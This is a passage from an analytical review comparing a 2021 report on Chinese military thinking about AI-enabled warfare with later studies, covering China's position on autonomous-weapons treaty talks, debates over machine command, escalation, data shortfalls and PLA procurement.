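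In the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), China supported negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". It said countries should first agree on how to characterize these weapons and what the rules would cover. The following month, 156 countries supported a UN resolution calling for urgent work on such an agreement, but China abstained. A working paper China (2025) submitted later that November called for military AI to comply with humanitarian law but did not mention a binding treaty.

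One of China's conditions then came closer to being met. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that included an agreed characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. China did not say that conditions were now mature, or whether the next stage should be treaty negotiations.

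On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. China was not among the five that voted against it, which were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's members met in November but agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and did not settle whether it would be binding. Russia had refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The talks will continue until 2028, and because the convention works by consensus, China can veto any definition broader than its own.

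## How later studies cite the report and compare with it

Researchers who cite the report tend to use it for background without discussing its boldest inference, that the PLA may seek to strike first with autonomous systems. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, cites the report for the three stages of Chinese military modernization. Stokes includes quantum computing in the third stage, whereas the report defines that stage by AI and autonomy and treats quantum computers as a possible source of computing power.

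*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the report twice. It first lists the report among earlier research on Chinese views of future war, then cites it to support the claim that Chinese strategists expect AI to make operations faster and more effective.

A book chapter on Chinese defense AI cites the report for the view that machines will support human control rather than replace it, but omits the minority who disagree. It also cites the report for the lack of an official consensus on the fundamental attributes of AI, whereas Pollpeter and Kerrigan were referring to the fundamental attributes of intelligent warfare. The difference matters because officers could agree about what AI is and still disagree about what a war fought with it would be like.

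### What the later studies read

Other researchers have since studied different Chinese material. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read a full year of military theory in *PLA Daily*. Bresnick used academic journals. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), combined journals with news coverage and officers' public statements. Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) is a short essay on *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the PLA's National Defense University. *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examined requests for proposals, in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work.

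| Study | Chinese material | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi | Military theory articles in *PLA Daily* | January to December 2023 | About 370, of which 132 refer to military AI |
| Bresnick | Journal articles | January 2020 to December 2022 | 130, of which 59 discuss obstacles |
| Wang and colleagues | Journals and news media | January 2024 to July 2025 | More than 100 articles |
| Mayer | *Science of Military Strategy* | 2020 edition | One book |
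| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposals related to AI | January 2023 to December 2024 | More than 9,000 |

Neither Mayer nor Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 report, so any ideas they share with it probably did not come from it.

Takagi's survey is the closest to a repeat of the 2021 study, and its design is better in that it can show what share of articles referred to military AI. Takagi read every theory article the newspaper published that year, and 36 percent of them did. That is 11 articles a month, against about one a month from *PLA Daily* in the 2021 sample. Interest had probably grown, but the two figures aren't comparable because Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for two particular terms, while Takagi counted any theory article that touched on the subject. The gap still makes it somewhat more likely that the 2021 sample missed relevant articles.

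Takagi also counted articles by the use they proposed for AI. Forty discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive warfare and 10 battlefield awareness. Some writers in the 2021 sample had called cognitive warfare the most important part of intelligent warfare, but in 2023 it got about a third as many articles as decision-making.

Xi's report to the 2017 party congress called on the PLA to speed up military intelligentization. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote the phrase from *China Daily*'s copy of the report, and Bresnick cites the state news agency Xinhua's copy for the same point. Takagi writes that Xi raised intelligentization at the 2022 congress, but wrongly adds that the 2017 congress did not mention it. The mistake doesn't change Takagi's counts, but it affects how to read them, because the articles of 2023 came more than five years into a campaign Xi had already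 endorsed and were not a first response to it.

### Who commands

The disagreement over command continued in 2023. Some of the articles Takagi read argue that people will always decide who wins a war, and that AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a technological "singularity" arrives. Others predict that AI will take over in three phases. In the first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model would draft plans for reconnaissance, firing and eventually whole operations. In the third, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat.

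After 2021, writers arguing for machine command began to cite ChatGPT and AI's high scores on the US bar exam and other tests, and inferred that AI might outdo most commanders. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, also gave them a better example. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and then beat AlphaGo. They argued that an AI might therefore learn to predict wars without studying any that people have fought. But war still differs from Go in the same ways, and an AI that trains in a faulty simulation will become good at fighting the simulated war rather than a real one.

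Takagi doesn't say how many of the 40 articles on decision-making take each of these views, so there is still no count behind the report's "most" and "a minority". Both views clearly continued to appear after the period the report sampled.

*What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research center, also describes a continuing debate. Its example of a scholar who insists on human creativity is Wang Ronghui. Wang made a very similar argument in an April 2019 article, and the paper may simply be describing that article, so this is weak evidence about opinion in 2026.

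Mayer asks which humans would be in command, a question the 2021 report hardly touches. In Mayer's reading, *Science of Military Strategy* presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to give junior officers more freedom. AI might then let senior leaders watch operations in detail and tighten the party's control. If so, humans could remain in control while most officers lost authority, and a newspaper article that supports human command might not support leaving authority with those officers.

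### Escalation and first strikes

The later studies differ most from the report, and from each other, on escalation. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a conflict. Takagi found warnings in the same newspaper that unmanned weapons increase the risk of unintended first strikes, and that operations could outpace political leaders until a crisis runs out of control. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think that emerging technologies could lead to more preemptive strikes and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues, who used the most recent material, found little discussion of escalation.

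The studies' dates don't explain much of this difference. Bresnick's period overlaps with the last eleven months of the 2021 sample, so Chinese scholars were writing about escalation in journals while Pollpeter and Kerrigan found nothing about it in newspapers from the same months. The two samples may share a writer. A Zhang Huang co-wrote the ethical review of intelligent warfare in the 2021 sample, and a Zhang Huang co-wrote a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs Review* that Bresnick cites for the warning that relying too much on AI could cause accidental escalation. If they are the same person, the worry was present in the community Pollpeter and Kerrigan were studying but appeared in a different kind of publication.

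The researchers' choice of material explains more. Bresnick searched a database for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "strategic stability", "deterrence" and "nuclear weapons". Such a search will turn up people who worry about strategic stability, so "most" here describes a group selected partly for its interest in the problem.

Wang and colleagues' sample had the opposite bias. Their 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*, and engineers who write about missile guidance have no particular reason to discuss how crises escalate. For some articles the researchers could read only an abstract or summary, so they could easily have missed a passing caution. They offer three explanations of their own for the lack of discussion: PLA researchers may not care about the risk of escalation, they may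 discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may regard it as a job for outsiders. The third explanation fits Bresnick's sample fairly well, since several of the articles on stability appeared in international relations journals.

The remaining difference is between *PLA Daily* before 2021 and *PLA Daily* in 2023. The source is the same, so either the newspaper's coverage changed or the smaller sample missed the warnings. Takagi gives no count of the warnings, which could come from very few articles. Such concerns also appeared later. In September 2024, *PLA Daily* ran an article by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, quoted by Wang and colleagues, warning that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by an unnamed "hegemonic country". This is close to the 2021 finding that cheap robots may make war more likely, but the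 article describes a danger from a rival, evidently the United States, so it isn't evidence that the researchers worry that China's own weapons might start a war.

This evidence gives little support to the inference that the PLA may seek to strike first. The articles Takagi read describe unmanned weapons as well suited to surprise attacks, as did some of the writers cited in the 2021 report. They also describe an *unintended* first strike as a danger. A military could hold both views whether or not it planned to attack first.

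### Data, trust and testing

On AI's weaknesses the studies agree, and the journals add technical detail that the newspapers in the 2021 sample mostly left out. Bresnick's authors describe four problems:

- **Records.** Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the PLA keeps some military data on paper and seldom digitizes it, so other units can't use it to train their systems.
- **Combat data.** The exercises that supply some of China's data lack the scale and intensity of a real war. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy is trying to deceive.
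- **Communications.** Drones produce more video than military networks can carry in real time, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances at all.
- **Standards and testing.** Developers lack shared standards for data and equipment, and no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they naturally describe many. It is more informative that 59 of the 130 relevant articles, or 45 percent, discuss obstacles at all. Most of the experts Bresnick cites also think the United States is ahead in military AI. This is consistent with the articles in the 2021 sample that said AI could help China catch up, which implies that China is behind, but the experts Bresnick cites sound much less confident.

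Some of the doubts are outdated, such as the claim in articles from 2020 to 2022 that AI can handle only narrow tasks and cannot reason beyond calculation. The problems with data have persisted. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers still lacked realistic data in 2024 and 2025, especially for underwater operations and air combat, and were trying to compensate with simulated data and with algorithms that learn from few examples.

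Wang and colleagues also found concern about whether officers know enough about AI to use it, an issue that barely appears in the 2021 report. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that because a model can't take responsibility for what it recommends, its users have to understand its limits, ask it the right questions and settle in advance who is accountable. Other writers worry about "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only the options the system offers, and about hallucinations, where a model invents facts. The debate in 2021 was mostly about whether a human or a machine should decide, whereas these writers assume that a human will decide with a machine's advice and ask whether officers can do that well.

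In the journals, Bresnick's experts also describe Chinese testing as weak, but they regard this as a fault to fix. They expect soldiers to distrust and misuse systems that nobody has tested properly. This complicates a common American view that China is less constrained in deploying such systems. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's introduction quotes a US national commission's warning that China may not be constrained by the "same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the US military, and Mayer similarly argues that China can deploy risky systems sooner because it faces fewer legal and ethical limits. The experts may not decide what the PLA does, though, and a government in a hurry could overrule them.

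### Is there an official concept?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of what intelligent warfare is, and that a doctrine for using AI would depend on one. Mayer argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* had already made intelligent warfare the dominant model of future conflict, and calls this a "decisive doctrinal turn". That edition came out before the report, so later events can't explain the disagreement.

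The kind of source might matter. A book from the National Defense University carries more institutional weight than a signed newspaper article, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample had no such books. Mayer has a point if the claim is that the PLA's senior academics had adopted the term and thought it important.

But adopting the term does not settle its meaning. Mayer's essay, which is only five pages long, quotes no definition of intelligent warfare from the book. Four years after that edition, Bresnick wrote that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war and was deliberately keeping its definitions vague. Bresnick's account supports the 2021 report, except that Pollpeter and Kerrigan treat the lack of a definition as a stage in an unfinished debate. If the vagueness is deliberate, the PLA may never officially settle that debate.

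### What the PLA tries to buy

The PLA itself issues requests for proposals, so they are better evidence of what it wants than commentators' writings. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was experimenting with AI very widely. In one request, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought tools to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to detect American ships and submarines.

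Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes, and none is for a major weapons system. The study also largely leaves out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, so it can't be used to test the 2021 writers' predictions about swarms. It doesn't count the requests by purpose, because many are too vague or cover several purposes. Readers can't check individual documents, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withhold the references due to the documents' sensitivity.

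Even so, the requests support two of the report's findings. Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected the PLA to put more effort into propaganda and disinformation, and the PLA has since asked companies for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. The many requests for decision-support systems, which assess a situation and suggest what to do, also fit the view that AI will advise commanders. They fit the opposing view nearly as well, though, because a system that recommends targets could be made to select them with little change to the software.

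The purchase requests seem to conflict with the report's finding that no article proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables". Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The type of source could easily explain the difference, because it would be awkward to argue in the military's own newspaper that its officers need AI's help to make decisions. Wang and colleagues are more cautious and list the use of advanced AI to make up for commanders' shortcomings as something to watch for. The PLA may well be buying the systems for this purpose, but the requests alone don't establish it, because such requests seldom show why the buyer wants a system, and other militaries with better-regarded officers are buying similar ones.

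The PLA's interest in a system also doesn't mean that it has fielded one. Stokes observed in February 2024 that public information about AI the PLA had fielded was sparse. Two years later, Wang and colleagues identified PLA units that use AI to manage warehouses, but found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the OODA loop. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test in which one operator could control more than 200 drones, which is the closest example to the swarms described in the 2021 articles.

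### The end of the Strategic Support Force

The report suggested that the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, might gain a larger role, and for a while this seemed likely. On 1 February 2024, Stokes told the congressional commission that the force appeared to control most of the PLA's resources for developing AI.

Less than three months later, in April 2024, the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force and replaced it with the Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force. The expectation was therefore wrong about the organization, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan had said only that the force "may" gain a greater role, and the 52 newspaper articles could not have revealed a reorganization more than three years away.

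The work continued after the reorganization. At the Information Support Force's founding ceremony, Xi called it a key pillar of the military's network information system. In June 2025 the PLA renamed a college and raised its rank to give the new force its own engineering university, whose courses include big data and intelligent vision. This suggests that networks and data have gained importance, as the 2021 writers wanted. The reorganization provides much less evidence about cognitive warfare, for which the deepfake requests are a better source.
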